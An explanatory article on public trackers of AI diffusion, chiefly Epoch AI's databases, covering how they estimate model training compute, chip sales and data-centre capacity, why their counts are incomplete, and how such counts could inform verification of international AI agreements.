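# Public trackers of AI diffusion and their blind spots

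## What AI trackers count and why the counts are incomplete

Public trackers of AI diffusion are open databases and regular reports in which researchers record how many AI models exist, how much computing went into them, where the chips are, how many people use the products, and what harms the press has reported. AI diffusion here means the spread of AI among those who build it, own the chips, use it or run agents with it. The researchers rarely see companies' internal records, so they work from published papers and company accounts, satellite images, surveys and news, and many of their figures are estimates.

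### Who keeps the best-known trackers

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It publishes free databases of AI models, chips, data centres and AI companies, and updates them throughout the year. Most of its money comes from donors. The largest is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU's AI Office.

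The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) has published the *AI Index* report almost every year since 2017, and the ninth edition came out in April 2026. The report gathers figures on research, technical performance, the economy, education, policy and public opinion, partly from outside partners such as Epoch AI. The *AI Index* lists academics and people from industry on its steering committee, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

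The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development launched its AI observatory website, OECD.AI, in 2020 to help governments put its AI Principles into practice. Its page *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes live dashboards on investment, research and policy, whereas Stanford publishes a yearly volume. Officials from member governments and other bodies help maintain OECD.AI's database of AI policies. A separate monitor collects AI incidents from the mainstream media every day, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the system.

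### Four counts that move separately

It helps to split AI diffusion into four counts: developers able to train advanced models, holders of chips, users, and running AI agents. These need separate counts because a country can have many AI users but nobody who can train an advanced model. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little human direction at each step.

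Most frontier AI developers rent their chips, so a count of chip owners does not show which developers use them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes this limit in its own figures, which cover only ownership. A second database, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. The location of the machines does not identify their users either. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about three quarters of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, but many of those machines serve remote customers through the cloud, so a developer can train a model without a data centre in its own country.

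*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) ranks the United States 24th in generative AI adoption, at 28.3%, although the country still produces more top-tier models than China. It reports adoption rates of 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates.

Open-weight models widen the gap between who uses AI and who develops it. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters and run them on their own machines, although some licences restrict what people may do with them. Other models are available only through the developer's programming interface or hosted service, and some are not available to the public at all. People who download an open-weight model can use an advanced system without being able to train one, and they may not appear in any company's usage records.

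Of the things trackers count, agents are the least tied to anything physical. Their number can't be worked out from the number of chips, because engineers keep finding ways to get more agent work out of the same chips. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of capacity for agentic inference (running models to do agents' work) at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. On those figures, a unit of computing power could carry about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The number of agents actually running may have grown faster or slower than this capacity.

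### Why governments want the counts

Governments negotiating an agreement on AI development need to know whom to include and, later, to detect violations. Counts of developers and chip holders help them decide whom to include. If the supercomputer dataset were representative of the world, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of supercomputer performance. Negotiators would still need to know what the dataset leaves out and whether the missing machines are in the same two countries.

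Enforcement requires more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body could not rule out prohibited use, operators would have to switch the chips off. This requires a list of clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests starting one by locating the chips at one moment, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitoring them with cameras or devices on the chips themselves. The paper expects chips to be easier to track than buildings because the chip supply chain is narrow, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

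*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for undeclared clusters through inspections, satellite and aerial images (including infrared), and open sources such as news reports and social media posts about construction. Public trackers already use satellite images and news. According to the paper, both are especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, which research groups have no power to carry out.

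*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that without restrictions, developers will probably run large training jobs in a few large data centres, but under a ban, anyone who cheated would do so covertly, for instance by distributing the work widely. So trackers' success at finding sites that companies are happy to announce is weak evidence that they would find the sites that matter to an inspector.

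### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. For language models of a common type, researchers get a good approximation by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Epoch AI's *Records* works this through for Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

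6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Regulators care about training compute because it is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the finished model. Epoch AI's *AI Models* notes that some regulatory frameworks use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Training Llama 2 70B took about eight times that much.

Training compute is an amount of work, but trackers measure a stock of chips by its speed, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). This is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the stock in peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists an older Google chip, the TPU v3, at only 0.06 H100e. A chip count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing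 which chips it includes.

Chip speed links the two units. One H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would perform 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in roughly 12 hours. Real training runs reach only 30 to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so the same work would take between 24 and 39 hours. The H100e figure has the same weakness because it comes from specification sheets, and chips with equal ratings can perform quite differently in practice.

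### Census, sample and model-based estimate

A census is a count of every member of a group. A sample is a count of part of the group, scaled up to the whole. A model-based estimate is calculated from a measurement of a related quantity.

Epoch AI's database of AI models looks most like a census, with a row for each of 3,731 models in late November 2026, but Epoch AI calls the list non-exhaustive. A model needs reliable documentation of its existence to be included. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* describes coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio. Because the list is not a random sample, its count cannot be scaled up to estimate the number of models in the world.

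Epoch AI has compiled aggregate data from a real sample, the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American members of a YouGov survey panel. Conclusions about Americans in general hold to the extent that these 5,000 people resemble the rest.

Chip sales figures are model-based estimates. Nvidia reports its revenue but does not consistently break it down by chip, so You and colleagues divide the revenue among chip types, then divide each part by an estimated price. For the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, they estimate sales of 147,645 units in the first quarter of 2022, with a range of 113,423 to 191,482. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is. The last digits are not meaningful, but the researchers leave figures unrounded because this makes the totals slightly more accurate.

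This range is a 90% interval, meaning the estimators believe it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Its width reflects their judgement about prices and product shares, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which follows from the sample size. If they misjudge a price badly, the true value can fall outside the range. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two from bottom to top, while its most speculative estimates of training compute, including the one for GPT-4, may be off by a factor of 31 in either direction.

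Coverage is the share of the real total that a tracker records. Suppose researchers have recorded 40 data centres. If the world has 100, their coverage is 40%; if it has 200, their coverage is 20%. They can't tell from their list which total is right, so they have to get it from somewhere else, and that figure is usually an estimate. This is why Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database gives the coverage as 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

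Coverage can also fall even as researchers find more data centres. If they have found 40 of 100, and then find 10 more in a year when companies build 50, their list grows from 40 to 50 but coverage drops from 40% to 33%. They also can't assume that the 100 missing sites are like the 50 they found, because small sites attract less news than large ones and places vary in how they publish building permits.

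### Three reasons why something goes uncounted

Counts are most often incomplete because whoever has the numbers, often a company, has no duty to publish them and doesn't. Chip companies do not consistently report unit sales. Cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers under contracts that often leave outsiders unsure who uses a given data centre. Epoch AI's database has training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), and Epoch AI had to estimate many of those. Disclosure seems to be getting worse. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much large AI companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year.

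In other cases people disagree about what to count. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China. You et al. put the same shipments at 3 million, because each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon and he had counted the pieces. Definitions can also differ within one organisation. In Epoch AI's documentation, a model counts as highly cited if it has over 5,000 citations, but on the main page for the same database the threshold is 1,000.

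The problem is harder to settle for counts of users. Besides the national rates above, Lynch gives a headline figure of 53% of the population using generative AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with a ranking that puts a country at 28.3% in 24th place, unless the two cover different populations or define users differently. More disclosure would not help much until the companies and statisticians agree on a definition.

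The last reason things go uncounted is that someone hides them. Smugglers conceal where chips go, and a government that meant to break an agreement would conceal a training run. Hidden things can still appear in some counts. If a smuggler buys chips that Nvidia first sold lawfully, Nvidia's accounts include the revenue and the estimate of worldwide sales includes the chips. But the chips are missing from the count for the country where they end up, and may still be counted in a country they have left.

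## Model databases built from published documents

Epoch AI's researchers compile their database of AI models from papers, announcements and news reports, so its contents depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers of most open-weight models publish enough for an outsider to calculate the training compute, but very little of that information has been available for the leading closed models of 2026.

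### How a model gets into the database

Besides reliable documentation, Epoch AI requires that a model have a learning component and have actually been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on similar systems does not qualify, because it contains no trained model.

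Staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria: over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), historical importance, or high cost. They can also use their discretion. To qualify on cost, a model must have cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million, so a model that qualified on cost a few years ago might not qualify today. In late November 2026, 1,128 of the 3,731 models (30%) were notable.

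Epoch AI finds new models by following the news, benchmark results and releases from the main AI companies, and by running an automated web search every week. Prominent releases such as GPT-4 usually enter the database within days. Less prominent ones can take months, so models from the most recent year tend to be undercounted until staff catch up, which can distort trends. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the yearly number of notable models had fallen slightly since 2021, and in one of its three scenarios it assumes that reporting lag explains the whole fall.

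The database grew from 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 to 3,731 in late November. Some of the 186 additions may be older models that staff found late, so the increase does not measure how many models were released in those months.

### How full the records are

A row in the database may contain little more than a model's name, date and developer. In late November 2026, these were the shares of the 3,731 records with a value in each field:

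| Field | Records with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | 3,640 | 98% |
| How the public can access the model | 2,881 | 77% |
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

Staff can usually find a developer's country on the first page of a paper, but rarely a chip count unless the developer reported it. Epoch AI calculates the cost figures itself from hardware and energy prices, so it needs several other details to produce them.

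Secrecy probably explains only part of these gaps, because many entries are research models whose developers had no particular reason to report how much compute they used. The record is fuller for notable models. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 (63%) of the 70 notable models from 2023 that had their own training run.

### Training compute worked out two ways

Llama 2 70B is one of the best-documented recent models, so it is a useful check on the two main methods of estimation. One method starts from the chips. Meta reported about 3.3 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips for the Llama 2 family, of which 1,720,320 went to the 70-billion-parameter model. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) An A100 can perform at most 311.84 trillion operations a second in the number format that Meta used. Epoch AI assumed that training reached 40% of this peak, a share known as utilisation:

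1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (311.84 × 10¹²) FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The other method is to count operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 2 70B, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more than the chip method.

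The two methods would give the same answer if utilisation had been 43.5%. The chip method would give 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 9.7 × 10²³ at 50%. Developers seldom report utilisation, and the database has it for only 63 models, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Counting operations would overstate the compute for a mixture-of-experts model if it used the total number of parameters, because only some of them are used for any one token. The chip method's estimate would nearly double if it used the 3.3 million hours for the whole Llama 2 family instead of the hours for the one model being estimated.

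More often, some detail is missing. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, but did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and a 16-bit format, which a large company would probably have used by then, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the missing format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

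Staff give each record a confidence label to reflect these gaps. They believe a "Confident" figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, and a "Likely" one within a factor of 10. These margins can leave it unclear whether a model crossed a legal threshold. If a "Confident" estimate is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be above or below 10²⁵, the level the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

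### When the developer publishes neither input

Developers of closed models often publish neither the chip-time nor the parameter and token counts. Epoch AI can then estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Its researchers collect the scores of models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit a curve that relates compute to score. They use each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score, then take the median across benchmarks.

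Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. But the named test cases are all open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, and outsiders can't run the same test on the closed models they need the method for.

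The method is also likely to overestimate how much compute newer models used, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. The researchers reduced this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They still thought the closed models were probably more efficient than that, and they did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer.

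The researchers do not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which perform extra computation while they answer. This raises their scores without adding to training compute. Since most leading developers now sell reasoning models, the method fails for many of the models that people most want to know about. Its estimates are also unsuitable for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because the researchers assumed that relationship to produce them.

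Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a company's passing remarks. It derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments, which suggested that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI applied the 40% to its own estimate, which rests on secondhand reporting, and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier model that Inflection AI had trained with that much compute.

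Other researchers have few alternatives. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) studies what drives model performance. Its parameter and token counts for large proprietary models are estimates from one website, lifearchitect.ai, because its authors knew of no other source. When they repeated the analysis without those models, they still found that growth in training compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

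### The closed models of 2026

Few closed models have public compute figures. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) records 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, with compute figures mainly from Epoch AI and the statistics website Our World in Data. All 35 open-weight systems had a figure, but 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, had none. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and does not claim they are representative, so the exact proportions mean little, but the gap between open and closed systems is large.

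In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, the largest run by mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but there is no public figure to check this against.

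Epoch AI keeps a separate list of models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. In November 2026 the list had 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Eight of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and the hardware available to their developers. It named another 22 models that might be above the threshold. Grok 4 was missing from the list even though Epoch AI estimates that it used about 50 times the threshold, so a model's absence does not show that it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

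This also makes forecasts hard to check. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The November 2026 list shows two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The true number could be close to any of the three projections.

Even an accurate figure would leave out much of the computing that goes into a model, because Epoch AI counts the training of the model itself but not experiments. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but thought that GPT-5 probably took more once experiments were included. Someone who looked only at the final training runs could think that OpenAI was scaling back, even though its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

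### Has disclosure really fallen?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models (large models that serve as the basis for many products) on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score in 2025 was 40, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023, though people usually cite the drop from 58 to 40.

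The comparison with 2024 overstates the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses rewritten indicators, several of which are harder to satisfy than before. It also adds four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, but even that isn't directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because some companies from the 2024 edition had dropped out.

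Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its flagship model, but Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that it no longer disclosed its training compute. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These reports mattered because companies had used them in 2024 to disclose information for the first time. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for disclosing the most basic facts about their models, including size.

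*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 of the 2025 indicators to old and new releases. It covered 41 releases with downloadable parameters, 14 of which also came with substantial access to training code and data. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3. Later releases lost a point for compute in ten cases and gained one in six. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and Islam and Zaman then checked every score, but not independently of each other, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

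Only two of the 41 releases met the indicator for compute used in the final training run. Costa still had compute figures for all 35 open-weight systems because Epoch AI can estimate compute from a model's parameter count and the size of its training data when the developer does not state the total. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded, and 37 of the 41 releases came with the size of the training data.

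Databases depend more on the developer's documents when a model is closed, meaning its weights are not public. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper and GPT-4 in a technical report that left out its architecture and training compute. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation for later models as a scattered mixture of launch posts, model pages and system cards (a developer's safety and performance reports on a model).

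Information about hardware is patchy even for the most popular open models. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's description page, code repository and linked paper for signs of the chips used in training, and a language model judged the weaker clues. They found no sign of any chip for more than 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

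The software can misidentify the chips used to train a model or miss them entirely. It treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, but a developer might mention CUDA only in the instructions for running a model. Some Chinese developers disclose their use of Huawei chips only in Chinese-language announcements, which the search did not cover. Estimating training compute also requires the number of chips and the training time, so the share of these models whose documents would support the chip method must be well below 60%.

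### Two definitions of a frontier model

Epoch AI's documentation defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released, but a July 2026 copy of the database's main page gives the top ten. The *Changelog* records that staff "clarified" the criterion on 2 May 2025, without giving a number. The documentation copy is more recent than the main page copy and gives a count of 138 frontier models, or 4% of the database, but it isn't certain which rule produced that count.

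The choice of cut-off affects any statement about "frontier models". For example, a developer whose largest model ranks seventh has a frontier model under only one of the two definitions. Researchers who use the label should therefore say which cut-off they mean, or apply their own to the compute figures.

A bigger difficulty is that both definitions rank models by compute, and staff can't rank a model without at least a rough figure. If a company releases the world's most capable model and discloses nothing about its training, staff can't apply either definition to it.

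### What the database can support

Epoch AI's data are most reliable for trends over many years. The estimate of roughly fivefold growth a year in frontier training compute has a 90% interval of 4 to 6, even though many of the individual figures could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Growth at that pace multiplies compute about 3,000 times in five years, which is far larger than the errors. Even if the trend were drawn from only two models five years apart, a threefold error in the later figure would change the estimated annual growth factor from 5 to about 4 or 6.2. With many models, the errors partly cancel unless most of them are in the same direction.

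The compute trend is least reliable for the earliest and most recent models. Most entries from before 2010 come from textbooks and reviews, so they represent the models that later researchers thought worth remembering. Compute figures for closed models are becoming scarce, and a trend line through the remaining models could flatten only because the largest training runs are missing.

The database is also a good guide to which prominent models exist, who made them and whether the public can use them, because those facts appear in any launch announcement. It can't include models that companies use only internally and haven't revealed.

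Country totals are much less reliable, although the country field is 98% complete. Chinese models have historically been less likely to count as notable, so Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement when it studied compute trends in China. A ranking of countries by notable models therefore partly reflects the notability criteria. Stanford's AI Index reuses Epoch AI's data, so it has the same problem.

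Models well below the frontier are easy to miss for similar reasons. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Its researchers thought the total number of published models at that level could easily be four times their projections. By June 2026 Epoch AI had recorded 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but a small count in a specialised field such as audio is not evidence that few such models exist.

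Fine-tuned variants, which developers make by training an existing model further, are the hardest to count. Where a family has many versions, staff prefer to record the one that used the most compute. In its projections, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, even though R1 is a reasoning model with abilities of its own. Epoch AI wanted to avoid tracking a potentially large number of variants, which is difficult, and accepted that some could be significant. This approach is sensible for a study of large training runs, but a regulator who used it to count the distinct systems people can use would get a number that is far too low.

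## Chips and data centres estimated from company accounts and satellite images

A developer can keep a model's training compute secret, but the chips it needs are harder to hide. The company that sells them usually has to report its revenue, and the company that runs them has to house them in a building with a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses the sellers' accounts to estimate how many chips exist, and satellite images to estimate how many are at particular sites.

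### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI uses the quarterly revenue reports of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, to estimate how many chips the company sells. It starts with a line called Compute, which excludes networking equipment such as cables and switches, and assumes that 95 to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip types, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives say about each quarter's results, and divides each type's revenue by its price.

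In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). Epoch AI estimates that the main Blackwell chip at that time, the B200, sold for between $33,000 and $42,000. If all the revenue came from chips sold at those prices, Nvidia would have sold about 260,000 to 330,000 of them.

Total revenue is the most certain number in this calculation. The price per chip is much less certain because Nvidia sells its chips in several forms. The most popular form of Blackwell is a rack of 72 chips with processors and networking equipment. Analysts' estimates of its price range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or about $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Nvidia reports some of that money as Networking revenue, and when another company assembles the servers, Nvidia earns nothing from the parts it doesn't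 make. Epoch AI took this evidence to suggest $35,000 to $40,000 per chip and then widened the range, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given shipment totals that can be used to check outside estimates. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and, on the corrected count, 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too few.

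The estimates add up to only 2% less than Nvidia's total. This could mean that Epoch AI assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, although Nvidia has been fairly specific about the split. Epoch AI may also have set its Blackwell prices too high. In H100e, overcounting Hopper chips does not make up for undercounting the same number of Blackwell chips, because a Blackwell chip is much faster.

The Hopper figure is also a weaker test than it looks. Huang said the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of the accounts gave Hopper about $126 billion, enough for 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at about $30,000. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so the close match between the model's total and his is not surprising. Epoch AI has several possible explanations for the extra $26 billion,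 including rounding, server parts and sales of a cheaper chip, but hasn't settled on one.

### Why Google, Amazon and Huawei are harder

Google has its AI chips, called TPUs, made for its own data centres, and for most of the period it sold none to outside customers. Epoch AI therefore starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors and said custom AI chips made up roughly 65 to 70% of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

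Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make, from the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and adds Broadcom's profit margin. If the margin is 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50 to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860, so the margin alone could change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. For the recent TPUv7, Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would buy 50% more chips.

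Epoch AI is least confident about its chip estimates for Amazon, which rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud business. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large sites that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and on guesses about how many of the chips were elsewhere. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

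This is a better test than the Nvidia comparison because Epoch AI published its number first. The miss shows how far off an estimate can be when there is no revenue figure to start from, though it doesn't show that the other estimates are equally far off. Epoch AI later calculated that the evidence from the two sites was compatible with 1.3 to 2.7 million chips. It now uses Amazon's figure, although Amazon said that the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

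Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 700,000, half of them 910Cs. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, but may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI stayed close to SemiAnalysis's projection, which is the most detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

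That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers, converted at the same rates, come to about 390,000 H100e, which is below its lower end. The smaller Chinese chip designer Cambricon is easier to count because its annual report gives the number of units sold, 117,436 in 2025. After subtracting an estimate for cheap chips used outside data centres, Epoch AI estimated that about 110,000 of these were Cambricon's main AI chip.

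The worldwide total leaves out some chips, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers' chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The total also counts chips that have failed or gone out of use, but this probably matters little while most chips are only a year or two old.

### From an image to megawatts to chips

Sales figures don't show where the chips are. To build its data-centre database, Epoch AI starts with a lead, such as a news report, company announcement or social media post, then looks for the site in satellite images. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised them as Amazon's because the buildings resembled a site the staff had already identified in Indiana.

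A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Staff tell the two apart by looking next to the building and on its roof for rectangular cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the size of the unit. Staff count and measure the units in the image and then calculate:

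IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the servers and the equipment that connects them. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other IT equipment)

For most chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power draw by 1.74 to account for overhead. A 1,000-watt chip therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power, and a 100 MW site could hold about 57,000 of them.

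Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains. Unless a company has disclosed this, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and assumes that they took one quarter to go into service. The assumed chip can matter more than the power estimate, and assuming the wrong generation can cause a large error in estimated computing capacity even if every fan is counted correctly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives a site in Nebraska 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and computing capacity would grow to 4.5 times its earlier level, so each megawatt would support 2.7 times as much computing.

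### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

The Omaha site also provides the clearest check on the cooling model. An overhead image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these details, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site states how much water the cooling system can circulate: 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally treat 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies:

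144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is very close for a calculation from a photograph, but the comparison tests only the first step. The 210.5 MW is the heat that one building's towers can remove, and Epoch AI still has to estimate how much of it comes from IT equipment and which chips are inside. The permit doesn't show either of these, or how much of its power capacity the site uses. According to Epoch AI, data centres of this kind typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

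### How wrong the power estimates can be

Epoch AI has a true figure for cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. At other sites, it compared the estimates with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips a company had announced, and they were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure. The errors were larger at first, but Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same sites, so it will probably be less accurate at new ones.

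A further analysis found that 80% of estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the real figure is between 71 and 140 MW. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the error could be as large as a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

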